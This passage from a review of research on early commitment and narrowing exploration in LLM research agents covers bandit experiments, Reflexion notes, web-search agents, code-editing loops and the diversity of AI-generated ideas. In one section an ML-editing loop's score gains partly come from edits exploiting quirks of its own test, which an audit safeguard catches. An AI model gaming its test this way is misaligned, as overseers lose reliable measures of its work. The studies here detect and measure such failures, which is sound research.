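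The researchers ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, which may understate its ability, although the smaller GPT-5-mini's score on this task fell from 64% to 54% with more reasoning. Splitting GPT-5's 48 queries among four separate runs and keeping the best result raised its score to 94%. A single run could have made all the same queries, so the improvement suggests that GPT-5 was committing to a branch too early. The tasks were designed to penalize early commitment, so they show that models can commit too early but not how often doing so would hurt a search of real literature.

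The buttons in these tests had arbitrary labels, whereas research areas have meaningful names. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) measured how much names matter. The models they tested chose among three options. In the simplest version, these always gave rewards of 75, 50 and 25, so trying each once was enough to find the best. The researchers scaled regret from 0 for always choosing the best option to 1 for always choosing the worst.

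When the options were labeled with random strings, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had a regret of 0.15, the same as UCB1. Its regret rose to 0.56 in a clothing-recommendation task where the names suggested the wrong item, but misleading names made no difference in a farming task. The open model OLMo 3.1 32B did much worse at farming. Its regret was 0.47 with random labels and 0.97 when "Productive Grassland" was the worst field and "Arid Desert" the best, so it chose the worst field almost every time. Accurate names often helped models do better than UCB1 because the models needed to explore less.

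An agent could similarly neglect a productive area because its name sounds unpromising. How a designer scores searches may also matter, since the models explored much more when payouts were negative than when they were positive.

### Higher rewards, more abandoned options

One possible remedy is to train a model on bandit problems. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this with two small versions of Qwen 2.5 in *When Greedy Wins*. They trained some models on worked examples of UCB's calculations and others by reinforcement learning, with a reward either for good payouts or for making the same choice as UCB. The table shows results for the larger model on problems with five options, over 64 runs of 300 rounds each, with suffix failures counted from round 150.

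| Agent | Average payout | Best option chosen | Runs with a suffix failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.79 | 63% | 0% |
| Trained on UCB examples | 1.05 | 81% | 6.2% |
| Rewarded for matching UCB | 1.05 | 86% | 9.4% |
| UCB | 1.04 | 81% | 4.7% |
| Greedy rule | 1.01 | 72% | 25% |

Training raised the average payout, and so lowered regret, but it also made the models more likely to abandon the best option. Both can happen because the average combines many very good runs with a few very bad ones. An agent that chooses the best option 94% of the time in 58 runs and 5% of the time in the other six averages 86%, the same as the third row of the table. The untrained model never abandoned the best option, but only because it kept choosing poor options often.

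The explanations from the model rewarded for matching UCB show why it gave up on options. The researchers' version of UCB gives an option tried n times in t rounds a bonus of C√(ln t / n), where C is a constant. In 98% of its explanations, the model used C√(ln(n + 1) / n) instead.

With C at 0.5, an option tried five times has a UCB bonus of 0.44 after 50 rounds and 0.53 after 300, and the bonus keeps growing. In the model's version, it stays at 0.30 no matter how many rounds pass. An option that falls behind therefore stays behind unless the leader's score drops.

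Chen and colleagues trace this to the training reward. As a run goes on, UCB increasingly chooses the option with the best record. It did so in 83% of the first 50 rounds, the length of a training run. Choosing that option therefore earned most of the reward, and the reward did little to teach the model the rest of the rule.

The 9.4% in the table is six failures in 64 runs. UCB had three failures, and that difference could easily be chance. The difference from the untrained model, which had none, is less likely to be chance.

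### What an agent's own notes do

In a design called Reflexion, the model writes short notes after each attempt on what worked and what to change, and reads them before the next attempt. *APEX* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared Reflexion with a memoryless agent in a maze of 25 rooms, using Gemini 3 Flash for both. Each agent had 20 attempts of ten moves.

Reflexion settled on a route to a room worth 40 and never found the room worth 80. The memoryless agent explored more widely and sometimes reached the room worth 80, but its average score was lower.

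Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in three text-adventure games with 50 attempts each. In most cases, Reflexion had a higher average score than the memoryless agent but a lower maximum. Over the last five attempts at each of nine games, Reflexion always had the higher average, for example 59.8 against 39.8 in *Zork I*. But in three of the nine, its score was identical in all five attempts.

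In one of these, *Pentari*, Reflexion scored 10 every time. The researchers' own agent, APEX, keeps a map of what it has tried and what it has seen but not tried. APEX averaged 46 on *Pentari*, so Reflexion had stopped improving well short of what was possible.

Comparing maximum scores favours an agent whose results vary more, even if it learns nothing. The memoryless agent also can't use its best result, because it forgets the room worth 80 as soon as the attempt ends. Still, a high maximum can matter more than a high average in research, because one important discovery may justify many failed attempts.

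Notes also help in many settings. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) tested three models on household, shopping and science tasks kept out of the agents' memories. Reflexion succeeded more often than a basic agent in all nine combinations of model and benchmark, although one margin was only 44.5% to 44.2%. The tests did not measure how many different approaches the agents tried.

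Wang and colleagues also describe how a mistaken lesson can return after being deleted. The lesson influences what the agent does, the agent records those actions, and the model later draws the same lesson from the record. Their direct evidence is a statistical association between earlier and later lessons. An operator who wants to reset an agent may therefore need to delete the records of its runs as well as its notes.

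### When an agent runs out of candidates

An agent can also keep returning to old successes because it can't think of anything else to try. *Explore or Confirm?* (Karim and Keon, October 2026) tested five models in a simulated protein laboratory. Each model had 60 measurements to find the best of 160,000 candidates, only 7% of which worked at all. The readings were noisy, so repeating some measurements could make sense.

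A simple program that tries small changes to its best candidate used 24% of its measurements on repeats. The share was 75% for Claude Opus 4.7, 91% for DeepSeek V3.1 and 94% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-6.1 Sol was closer to the program, at 44%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro repeated too few measurements, at 14%. All five models ended with a worse candidate than the program did.

These figures are for an artificial set of candidates. On data from a real protein, GPT-6.1 Sol did about as well as the program, while DeepSeek V3.1 tested an average of only 2.4 different candidates per run.

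Karim and Keon then investigated why the three models with the most repeated measurements kept repeating them. Giving these models a summary of their readings changed the share of repeats by at most five percentage points, so they weren't simply losing track of their results. Noise wasn't the main reason either, because at least half of their measurements were still repeats when every reading was exact. A list of untried candidates reduced repeats in all three models, and on real protein data it led two of them to much better final choices. The models mainly lacked new candidates, although from a log alone they would have seemed to be relying too heavily on their early successes.

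Citations add new candidates to a literature search only if the agent follows them up. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026), researchers planted complete solutions where agents would come across them. On AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps, agents found the solution in more than 90% of runs but used it in at most 6.3%. On the programming benchmark SWE-Bench, they found it in 53–98% of runs and used it in 6–17%. Some agents may have had reason to distrust an answer with no clear source, which would be less of a concern with an ordinary citation.

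### Early commitment in web search

Of these cases, web-search agents are the closest to literature search. In *Explore Before Committing*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied agents that answer difficult questions by searching and reading web pages. They classified each failed run by the first mistake it couldn't recover from.

On the BrowseComp benchmark, whose questions give several vague clues to an obscure fact, about 78% of failures came from poor exploration, such as pursuing the wrong direction from the start. On the GAIA benchmark, only about 6% did, and more of the failures came from putting the evidence together. How much exploration matters therefore depends heavily on the task. An open-ended literature search is probably more like BrowseComp, because it usually starts with several plausible directions.

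The researchers also ran the same agent five times on each question and measured the Jaccard overlap between the runs' search queries. On BrowseComp, the average overlap fell from 0.53 in the first round to 0.16 in the third. On GAIA and a third benchmark, FRAMES, it was still above 0.54. Runs on BrowseComp thus started with similar queries and soon diverged, as they would under lock-in. But the overlap is measured between runs, so it doesn't show that any one run was narrowing. Runs could also diverge harmlessly if several routes led to the right answer.

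To study commitment, Zhou and colleagues measured the proportion of queries in each run that investigated a specific candidate answer and how often the agent changed direction. For example, an agent that used 20 queries to investigate four candidates one after another would have changed direction three times, a switching rate of 0.15.

Runs that focused on specific candidates but rarely switched succeeded 25% of the time, and runs that switched often without specific candidates succeeded 26% of the time. The most successful runs focused on specific candidates and switched often. This is a correlation, and question difficulty may have affected both how agents searched and how often they succeeded.

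An experiment by Zhou and colleagues gives more direct evidence. Their agent proposed up to five directions, investigated each in a separate search, and compared the evidence before answering. With Qwen3.5-122B, this raised accuracy on a small set of BrowseComp questions from 46.7% to 60.0%. However, running the ordinary agent five times and keeping its most confident answer achieved 58.3%. Most of the improvement therefore came from making several independent attempts rather than from choosing the directions in advance.

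### From small tasks to a research agent

Small tasks let researchers change one cause at a time. Summarising the record tests whether a model can read its results, changing the labels tests its prior beliefs, and supplying a list of candidates tests whether it has run out of ideas. In a real literature search, these causes vary together and nobody knows which area is best.

The button tasks are easier than literature search in some respects. By the Lai–Robbins formula, ruling out an ordinary area in the ten-area example takes about 1.6 times as many searches as the presses needed to rule out a poor button, and there are nine ordinary areas and only four poor buttons. The buttons also pay out immediately, with no errors from a judge.

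In other respects, the tasks may exaggerate the danger. A research area can lead an agent to other areas or run out of new findings, which doesn't happen with buttons. The failure rates in these tests therefore can't be used to estimate how often a research agent would fail.

The results also apply most directly when the language model decides where to search. In a system such as ShinkaEvolve, a program chooses which earlier result to build on, and the model only proposes what to try from there. Models can be good at proposing candidates. Harris and Slivkins asked GPT-4o to suggest five titles for a paper from its abstract, then had UCB1 choose among them, with similarity to the real title as the payoff. In six areas of physics, the average payoff was between 0.68 and 0.83, compared with 0.39 to 0.52 when the candidates were titles of related papers. But an abstract describes what the title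 should cover, so the experiment doesn't test whether a model would suggest an area that nothing in its prompt mentions.

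## Experiments and case records from long research loops

When a research loop runs for days, nobody knows what the neglected directions would have produced, so the evidence has to come from detailed logs and from tests on data the agent never saw. He et al. collected both for agents that edit machine-learning code, in what appears to be the closest study so far to a controlled experiment on narrowing in such loops.

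### Varied edits, fewer ideas

He and colleagues ran the loop on four tasks: training a small language model from scratch, teaching a model to follow instructions, training one to solve maths word problems, and improving the program that writes prompts for a fixed model. In most runs, Claude Opus 4.7 proposed the edits. The researchers followed the loop for up to 500 rounds and compared versions of it at round 300.

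They measured diversity in four ways:

1. Surface diversity is the average difference in text between pairs of edits among the last 20 accepted. It counts the characters one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one edit into the other, as a fraction of their length.
2. The number of active ideas comes from one-sentence descriptions of what each edit was for. An algorithm groups descriptions with similar embeddings, then counts the groups that recently gained a member.
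3. Mechanism entropy is the Shannon entropy of the last 20 accepted edits over nine categories, such as optimizer, architecture and data.
4. Corpus similarity is the cosine similarity between an edit's description and the closest of 1.1 million abstracts from research papers on machine learning and language processing.

Over 500 rounds, surface diversity barely changed on any task, while the number of active ideas fell by 50 to 70%. On the instruction task, mechanism entropy fell from 1.76 at round 30 to 1.18 at round 300, equivalent to a drop from 5.8 equally common categories to 3.3. Corpus similarity rose from 0.60 to 0.72, so the descriptions became more similar to published work. Corpus similarity is the weakest of the four measures because it agreed only moderately with researchers' ratings of the edits' novelty.

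In one logged run of the first task, early edits changed the type of normalization layer, increased the amount of text the model processes at once, and added dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Five example edits from rounds 250 to 290 all adjusted the optimizer or the learning-rate schedule. One raised the warm-up period from 200 steps to 240, and a later one cut it to 220. By round 200, 74% of accepted edits on this task were adjustments like these. A simple program that classified edits using only the changed code gave a late-stage figure of 71%, so the pattern doesn't depend on how a language model described the edits.

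Such narrowing isn't necessarily a fault. An agent can switch to a better normalization layer only once, so small adjustments will make up more of its later successes. Whether the narrowing did harm depends on what the edits achieved.

### Gains that shrank on other tests

Each task had three sets of tests. The agent optimised its score on the first set. The second set, the audit, measured related abilities on different data, and the agent never saw the results. The researchers ran the third set, the blind test, once at the end, and no part of the loop used it. On the maths task, for example, the agent optimised its score on the GSM8K benchmark. The audit used a harder maths benchmark and a set of science questions, and the blind test used a different collection of word problems.

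After 300 rounds, the gains on the agent's own test were 2.0 to 2.6 times the audited gains. On the maths task, the agent's score rose by 11.7 percentage points and the audit score by only 4.4. Some loss is normal when the test changes. To estimate how much, He and colleagues applied 12 improvements from published training recipes, and on average 93% of the gain carried over to the audit. For eight edits designed to exploit quirks of the agent's own test, 11% carried over. The ordinary loop's gains carried over at an average of 44%, which suggests that it collected both kinds of change.

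The researchers also tested a loop that ignored its results when choosing edits. It picked at random from 200 edits that the model had proposed in the first round. Its gain on the agent's test was about half that of the ordinary loop, which adapted to its results for 300 rounds, but 78% of the gain carried over to the audit. The two loops' audited gains were therefore similar: 4.1 points against 4.4 on the maths task, and almost identical on the first task. On the other two tasks, the ordinary loop's audited gain was about a fifth larger.

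The high carry-over of random edits doesn't prove that variety helps. A search may find the real improvements first and exploit quirks of its test later, so the random edits may have carried over better only because that version had made less progress. A fairer comparison needs a more varied search that gains as much on the agent's own test.

### A remedy in three parts

He and colleagues built such a search by adding three safeguards to the loop. They call the result Diversity-Aware Proposal Sampling, or DAPS. It works as follows:

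1. The model proposes eight edits, each with a one-sentence description.
2. A program sorts the edits into the nine categories. It gives each edit a weight of 1/p, where p is its category's share of the last 20 accepted edits.
3. The program discards any edit whose description has a cosine similarity above 0.85 with one of the last 200 accepted descriptions.
4. It draws one of the remaining edits in proportion to the weights, tests it, and keeps it if the score improves.
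5. Every ten rounds, it compares the gain on the agent's test with the gain on the audit. If the gap is too large, it restores the last version that passed and tells the model that the check failed, without revealing any scores.

Suppose 12 of the last 20 accepted edits adjusted the optimizer and one changed the data. An optimizer edit gets a weight of 1/0.6, or about 1.7, and a data edit gets 1/0.05, or 20. If seven of the eight new proposals adjust the optimizer and one changes the data, the program picks the data edit 63% of the time, compared with 12.5% with equal weights. If all eight adjust the optimizer, the weights make no difference, so the method works only if the model still occasionally proposes something unusual.

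DAPS gained almost as much as the ordinary loop on the agent's test and far more on the audit, where it gained 8.5 points on the maths task compared with the ordinary loop's 4.4. It added about 1.4% to the running time. The table shows averages over the four tasks at round 300. The last column gives the fall in the number of active ideas since round 60.

| Version of the loop | Gain on the agent's test, relative to the ordinary loop | Share of the gain that carried over to the audit | Fall in active ideas |
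|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loop | 100% | 44% | 68% |
| Higher temperature | 94% | 46% | 61% |
| Random edits | 50% | 78% | Not reported |
| Favouring rare categories only | 99% | 58% | 46% |
| Rejecting near-duplicates only | 98% | 61% | 39% |
| Reverting after a failed audit only | 95% | 67% | 55% |
| Rare categories and near-duplicates | 99% | 71% | 28% |
| All three (DAPS) | 98% | 79% | 21% |

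The first two safeguards do not use the audit, yet together they raised the share that carried over, from 44% to 71% on the audit and from 41% to 67% on the blind tests. These increases are the best evidence that the narrowing did harm, because the two safeguards only change which of the model's proposals the loop tests.

However, the harm may have arisen because the ordinary loop missed better ideas, or because it tested so many near-identical edits that some scored well by luck. An agent that keeps trying slightly different warm-up periods will eventually find one that happens to suit its test. A literature search could miss better ideas in much the same way, but the second problem would arise only if the judge gave noisy verdicts or was easily satisfied with more of the same.

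The last column probably overstates the benefit of rejecting near-duplicates. The filter and the count of active ideas use the same kind of embeddings, so removing similar descriptions is bound to raise the count. The audited and blind gains don't have this problem.

Raising the model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its word choices are, barely helped. Going from 0.7 to 1.2 raised mechanism entropy only from 1.18 to 1.24. He et al. argue that a higher temperature varies the details of an edit but does not change the model's preference for certain categories.

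### Feedback or habit?

He and colleagues explain the narrowing in three steps. The model initially favors some kinds of edit, and the loop accepts some kinds more often than others. The model then imitates the accepted edits in its history, which is the only self-reinforcing step.

The first two steps can produce a very uneven record on their own. Suppose half of the model's proposals adjust the optimizer and a tenth change the architecture, and the loop accepts 20% of the former and 5% of the latter. In 200 rounds, it would accept an average of 20 optimizer edits and one architecture edit. The ratio is 20 to one among accepted edits, compared with five to one among proposals, even if the model never reads its history. This would make the record uneven from the start, whereas He and colleagues observed a decline over time. Imitation could cause a decline, but so could running out of large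 improvements.

Separating these explanations would require a loop that hides the history from the model but lets it keep the improved code. He and colleagues did not test one. Their random-edit loop removes the history, but it also stops the model from responding to the current code, and they report no diversity figures for it. Another version emphasized the history more by adding Reflexion-style notes before every proposal. The number of active ideas fell by 59%, slightly less than in the ordinary loop, which is some evidence against the history being the main cause.

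From their explanation, they also predicted that favouring rare categories would preserve more ideas than rejecting near-duplicates. Instead, rejecting near-duplicates preserved slightly more.

Most of the results come from three runs per task, with five for the first task. With three runs, a 95% confidence interval extends about 2.5 standard deviations on either side of the average. On the instruction task, the interval for the share of the gain that carried over is 29–63% for the ordinary loop and 68–92% for DAPS. The difference is therefore unlikely to be chance, but three runs are too few to show which single safeguard works best. They are also too few to reliably catch an occasional failure. If 30% of runs locked onto a poor direction, all three would avoid it about a third of the time.

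The narrowing itself seems robust, since it also appeared on the instruction task with two other language models and with Aider, a different coding agent. In a single run of 1,000 rounds, mechanism entropy fell further, to 0.94, and only 31% of the gain carried over. In two short runs on an unrelated task, speeding up a program that analyses log files, the number of active ideas fell from 11 to 5.

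None of this shows lock-in, since the model's initial preferences would explain why it adjusts the optimizer, whatever happened early in a run. *Fork-and-Flush* (2026) provides better evidence. It followed eight independent runs of one agent on the same research task. The runs settled into five different groups of ideas, or "idea basins", and stayed there. Their scores levelled off at substantially different values, and the gaps remained after considerable extra computing time. Since the agent and the task were the same, chance must have influenced where each run ended up.

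The researchers then split runs into several continuations, clearing the chat history but keeping the files the agent had produced. The continuations ranged more widely across ideas. This suggests that the history had helped keep the agents on similar ideas, but splitting a run also creates more chances to switch ideas, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the history. Periodically summarising the history, as many agents already do, had not been enough to get them to move on.

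Both studies used tasks in which an agent builds on its own earlier work. An accepted edit changes which edits will work next, so switching to another approach can mean giving up earlier gains. This is less of a problem in a literature search, because finding a paper in one area doesn't make papers elsewhere less useful. But the agent's notes and half-formed hypotheses can have a similar effect if it judges new papers by how well they fit those notes and hypotheses.

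### Ten weeks with one agent

Case records cover fewer runs than experiments but describe an agent's decisions in more detail. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) put a language model in charge of designing an unusual kind of image classifier. Over about ten weeks, it made roughly 100 changes, one at a time. It had to keep any change that beat the current best design and undo the rest.

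The brief listed directions the agent might explore, but the agent never proposed several of them on its own, including distillation, in which a network learns to imitate a larger one, and curriculum training, which presents examples in a planned order. Instead, it kept adjusting whatever had recently worked, which Safdar and Saadeldin call "success-chasing". Nine of the first 13 changes succeeded, but only six of the next 29 did.

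In the clearest example, near the end, one new component raised accuracy by 0.26 percentage points. The agent's next five proposals were variations on that component, and all five failed. The agent had recognised the problem, since its notes from this period include the advice to "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family", but the next proposal was another variation.

A low success rate doesn't prove that the agent was looking in the wrong place, because a good design is harder to improve than a poor one. Testing this would require trying the neglected directions. The researchers did something like this in the last phase by giving the agent a menu of five directions and requiring it to assess the novelty of each proposal. The agent tried versions of all five, and one of them produced the 0.26-point improvement. But the gain is small, and the researchers didn't repeat every successful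 experiment with other random seeds.

Safdar and Saadeldin attribute most of the narrowing to their own rules. An agent that must keep or undo each change to a single design cannot develop two designs side by side, or combine two ideas that each fail on their own. They point out that the share of proposals that changed code, not just settings, rose from 5% to 76% after they gave the agent access to research papers. But they authorised code editing and asked for new mechanisms at the same time, so the increase shows only that instructions and tools matter.

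Some habits seemed to come from the model itself. After a bold idea failed, the model proposed only small changes for several turns, even when the rules allowed another bold attempt. When it searched the literature, it kept returning to a small set of familiar, well-cited papers and rarely used recent or less-cited ones. Safdar and Saadeldin observed this narrow literature search directly, but they attribute it to the model's training and did not test whether past success made it worse.

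The agent also relied on past successes when the problem had changed. On the first image benchmark, turning off a technique that blends training images raised accuracy by 0.68 points. The agent kept it off for a larger benchmark, where turning it back on raised accuracy by 0.77 points. It rechecked such settings only after the researchers told it to. A literature agent with a long memory could make the same mistake by favouring an area that was useful for an earlier question.

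A single run can show that a behavior is possible and sometimes rule out explanations for it. The brief mentioned distillation, so this agent did not neglect it for lack of being told. But one run cannot show what the agent would have done under other rules, or how common the behavior is. Something that happens in only 5% of runs could still appear in the one run that researchers record, and they may be more likely to publish a run in which something striking happened.

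### When staying put helps

An agent can also change direction too readily. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, studied both problems in Station, an environment in which six agents choose their own research directions, run experiments and publish papers for one another. The researchers gave the agents the questions behind three published papers but not the answers, then counted how many of each paper's 10 to 12 main findings they rediscovered. The agents rediscovered 63% on average, compared with 14–21% for the other systems tested.

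Every 50 time steps, each agent receives a prompt to review its own work. For one of these prompts, it must check whether it is "deadlocked into a single method class" or switching directions after only a few failed experiments. Du and Chung describe both as common faults in the prompt, but they did not measure how often agents become stuck.

Du and Chung's main experiment on this question suggests that persistence helps. A supervising agent requires each of the other agents to stay with its chosen direction for at least 60 of the run's 300 time steps. When Du and Chung removed both the supervisor and the reviews, the share of findings recovered on one task fell from 76% to 58%, and the average project length fell from 67 steps to 55.5. Each figure comes from three runs, and because the researchers removed both mechanisms together, the enforced commitment may not explain the whole difference.

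Persistence could help because a good area often produces nothing in its first few searches, as in the ten-area example. The chance of finding nothing in a good area falls to 4% over 20 searches, so an agent that has to keep going is less likely to abandon one too early. The agent also spends longer in poor areas, but this matters less in Station because four other researching agents can work elsewhere.

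The agents still tended to drift towards questions with an obvious measure of success. One task asked how a type of neural network represents time. The agents often worked on improving the network's memory, which they could measure with a score, and paid less attention to how the memory worked. They recovered only 42% of the findings on this task. Du and Chung compare this to looking for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. In a literature search, a judge that easily recognises one kind of useful paper could have the same effect.

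Longer runs also added little. The agents had recovered 61% of the findings on average after 100 time steps and 63% after 300. They may have become stuck, but the remaining findings may also have been harder, since many required building on earlier results.

In three runs on the same task with Gemini as its model, the comparison system AI Scientist-v2 recovered between none and 75% of the findings about what a network represents internally. Early choices might help explain this range, as Du and Chung found that the comparison systems often chose unsuitable things to look for early on, which hindered their later analyses.

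### Exploration time that agents did not use

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) required agents to explore before writing, after agents in their pilot runs settled too quickly. In the main experiment, they gave Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and $3,000 for model use, with separate credits for running experiments. The agent could not start writing its paper for the first 48 hours unless a second agent judged that it had explored enough.

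The rule didn't work. The first question was about controlling a language model's personality. The agent planned to compare three methods over 36 to 48 hours, but after seeing some encouraging results from the first, it ignored the other two and stopped exploring after five hours. The second question was about detecting when a prediction model becomes unreliable. The agent tried six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours. It then decided to write a paper arguing that no such approach would work, and didn't change course in the remaining 110 hours.

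In the first case, the agent seems to have focused its search on an early success, whereas in the second it gave up on options after weak evidence against them. Kirgis and colleagues say that the agents usually tested their most ambitious idea first, on small or artificial datasets, and dropped it when the test failed. Because the agents rarely went back, they ended up with their least ambitious ideas. A time requirement cannot fix this if each test is too small to be informative.

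Over 15 rounds of revision, the agents' own automated reviewer never recommended accepting a paper. Both agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and they finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent. The researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both results, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They were impressed by the agents' literature reviews, although the finished papers cited only 16 works against the original's 52 for the first question, and 36 against 69 for the second.

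In another run on the second question, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, the agent spent most of its budget trying different hypotheses and had little left to test its best candidate properly. Kirgis and colleagues count this as a repeat of the same general failures, but in terms of exploration it is closer to the opposite problem, searching too broadly.

The study's five runs, two of them pilots, are too few to show which fault is more common. The coauthors disagree about the cause, which some call "epistemic lock-in" and others see as a lack of creativity or poor judgment. The task may also have contributed, because it required a finished paper and gave the agents no option to report failure.

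The agents could have started again by handing the question to a new subagent whose context left out the failed attempts. They often used subagents for other work but rarely for this. A fresh start would also have helped show whether the weak approach came from the history or from the model's tendencies.

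## AI-generated ideas and citations compared with human research

Human research gives some idea of how widely an agent could have searched, because many people have worked in the same areas and published what they found. It is an imperfect reference point, because researchers also follow fashion, funding and one another's successes. But the comparison can show how narrow a language model's ideas are before it has any record of success. The experiments on research loops couldn't separate this initial narrowness from the effects of feedback.

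### Ideas from the same starting papers

Tang and Yang grouped papers from 12 fields into 155 areas and drew 11,520 sets of five related papers. In each run, an agent read the titles and abstracts in one set, then proposed a research idea. Runs with five agent frameworks and five language models produced 219,655 usable ideas.

In the simplest framework, the model answers a single prompt. The other four can search for more papers, but only those available when the starting papers came out. AI Scientist revises its idea in up to five rounds. ResearchAgent moves from a problem to a method to an experiment, scoring its drafts along the way. Agent Laboratory simulates a conversation between a postdoc and a PhD student, and Co-Scientist runs a tournament.

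Tang and Yang compared the ideas with human papers on four measures.

| Measure | How they calculated it | AI ideas | Human papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth | Average cosine distance between all pairs in an area | 0.554 | 0.599 |
| Distance from the start | Cosine distance from the centre of the five starting papers | 0.322 | 0.410 |
| Coverage of coming topics | Share of the field's most common keywords in the following year | 28.5% | 36.5% |
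| Estimated impact | Citation score, taken from the 20 most similar human papers for each AI idea | 0.387 | 0.492 |

The breadth comparison uses the starting papers as the human papers, sampled so that both collections are the same size. The other measures use later papers that cite at least one of the starting papers. A language model first reduced every idea and paper to its research question and methods, so that differences in format wouldn't affect the measured distances.

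Breadth is an average over pairs, so a gap of 7.5% can hide a lot of repetition. If copies of one paper replaced 27% of the human papers, about 7% of all pairs would have a distance of zero, and breadth would fall from 0.599 to 0.555. Breadth could fall by the same amount if every idea were slightly closer to every other, so the gap could reflect either a few very popular ideas or a general lack of range. It appeared in 11 of the 12 fields, all except mathematics.

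On the second measure, if the five starting papers were all 0.5 apart, each would lie about 0.23 from their centre. An idea at 0.322 would then be a little further out than the papers it came from, and the average human paper, at 0.410, would be further still. But the human papers could more easily end up far from the centre, because a paper counts as a follow-up if it cites one of the five, even in passing and on a different subject, whereas the agent had to build on all five.

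The impact estimate is the least reliable of the four. Among human papers, the citations of similar papers predict a paper's own citations only weakly, with a correlation of about 0.16. According to the results table, the human figure is also based on the follow-up papers' own citations rather than those of similar papers. Papers cited more than average usually have more citations than similar papers do, so some gap would appear even if the AI-generated ideas were just as good.

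Tang and Yang also found that about 90% of the ideas introduced a method that the starting papers lacked, but only 10.5% introduced a new research question. A literature agent with this tendency would look for new ways to answer its existing questions, so its queries could look varied while covering the same problems.

### A single prompt is about as narrow

The results for each framework help to separate the effect of the loop from that of the model.

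| Framework | Breadth | Distance from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Single prompt, no search | 0.546 | 0.265 |
| Agent Laboratory | 0.541 | 0.382 |
| AI Scientist | 0.548 | 0.320 |
| Co-Scientist | 0.563 | 0.328 |
| ResearchAgent | 0.570 | 0.313 |
| Human papers | 0.599 | 0.410 |

With a single prompt, the breadth of ideas is 0.053 below the human level, slightly more than the gap of 0.045 for all the AI-generated ideas together. Much of the gap must therefore come from the model, or from asking it to combine five abstracts into one idea. The four frameworks with loops produced slightly broader ideas, with an average breadth of 0.556. Their loops may still have had a narrowing effect, because these frameworks could also search for papers, which may have widened their ideas while revision and selection narrowed them.

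Agent Laboratory's ideas moved furthest from the starting papers but ended up closest to one another. This may be because its prompt calls for a plan that names the machine-learning models to use and the datasets to train them on, whatever the field. Ideas that started from five papers on wastewater treatment would then move away from those papers, but always toward machine learning. An agent can thus move far from its starting point without exploring widely, and an operator who tracks only that distance could miss how similar the ideas are.

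Combining several models increases the diversity of ideas only a little. The average distance between ideas from different models was 0.570, about a third of the way from the overall AI figure to the human one. GPT-5.4, the strongest model tested, produced the narrowest range of ideas, with an average distance of 0.518 compared with 0.585 for the matching human papers. Tang and Yang ran it on only a small sample from 2022, so this is weak evidence that stronger models generally produce a narrower range of ideas.

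Each run in this study started afresh and produced one idea, with no record of which earlier ideas had succeeded. The results therefore show how narrow an agent's ideas are at the start, but not how much narrower they would become over hundreds of cycles in which the agent reads records of its own successes.

### Agents that talk to one another

A group of agents with different roles might produce a wider range of ideas than a single agent. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with more than 10,000 research proposals. In each session, several agents with assigned personas discussed a topic, and their discussion became one proposal. The researchers ran 50 separate sessions on each of 20 topics for every type of group.

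The researchers measured diversity with the Vendi score, which resembles the effective number of areas but doesn't require sorting proposals into areas. To calculate it, a program takes a table of the similarities between all pairs of proposals, divides it by the number of proposals, finds the eigenvalues of the result, and takes the exponential of their Shannon entropy. Two unrelated proposals score 2, two identical ones score 1, and two with a cosine similarity of 0.8 score about 1.4. The score agreed with human experts in 87% of comparisons.

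Groups of simulated junior researchers scored 8.08 for variety, and groups of simulated experts from different disciplines scored 4.65. Groups with a senior leader scored about as low as the experts. The experts' proposals were rated higher for quality, at 8.50 out of 10 against 7.88. Senior personas produced more variety than junior ones when all the agents spoke as equals, so seniority alone wasn't the cause. Chen and colleagues attribute the low variety to the combination of expertise and hierarchy, which leads agents to agree with whoever has authority.

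As groups grew from three to seven agents, the score per agent fell from 1.03 to 0.47, so the total rose only from about 3.1 to 3.3. Ideas became more spread out from round to round within a session, but separate discussions of the same topic kept arriving at similar proposals.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the main cause is how the agents interact, not a shortcoming of the model. This is compatible with the results for single prompts, because their study compared types of group with each other and had no baseline of human papers. A model could be narrow to begin with and become narrower in a badly organised group. Chen and colleagues also found that models with stronger alignment training, which teaches a model to behave as people want, produced more similar proposals of about the same quality.

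Agents that share a list of promising areas would influence one another in a similar way. But no agent in these discussions learned whether a proposal had worked, so the groups reinforced agreement rather than success.

### Do crowded areas win more often?

An agent that learns from success needs a signal of what succeeded, and that signal may itself favour well-studied areas. Zampa (2026), in *Following the Crowd*, looked for this pattern in a University of Zurich project in which AI agents write complete papers on economic policy. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, compares the papers in pairs, with one another and with human papers from leading journals.

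Zampa measured how crowded each paper's surroundings were, using 1.7 million economics abstracts. For each paper, a program found the 100 most similar abstracts and averaged

e^((s − 1)/τ),

where s is the cosine similarity and τ sets how quickly an abstract's weight falls as it becomes less similar. With τ at 0.1, an abstract with a similarity of 0.9 counts for 0.37 and one with a similarity of 0.7 for 0.05. A high average means that many published papers lie very close by.

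Among 928 AI-generated papers, an increase of one standard deviation in this score was associated with 45 more Elo points (95% CI 7 to 83), equivalent to a 56% chance of beating an otherwise equal paper. The estimate ranges from 33 to 95 points depending on τ. Among 41 human-written papers, the same increase was associated with 11 more points (95% CI −34 to 56).

The agents may do better work in crowded areas because they have more examples to learn from, or the judge may prefer subjects it knows. Zampa leans towards the first explanation, because a judge with that preference should also favour human papers on familiar subjects. The human sample is too small to settle this. Its interval includes 45, so the human papers could have the same advantage as the AI papers. The human papers also all come from top journals, so their quality may vary too little for the judge to detect. A third possible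 explanation is that crowded topics have better public data, which these agents depend on entirely.

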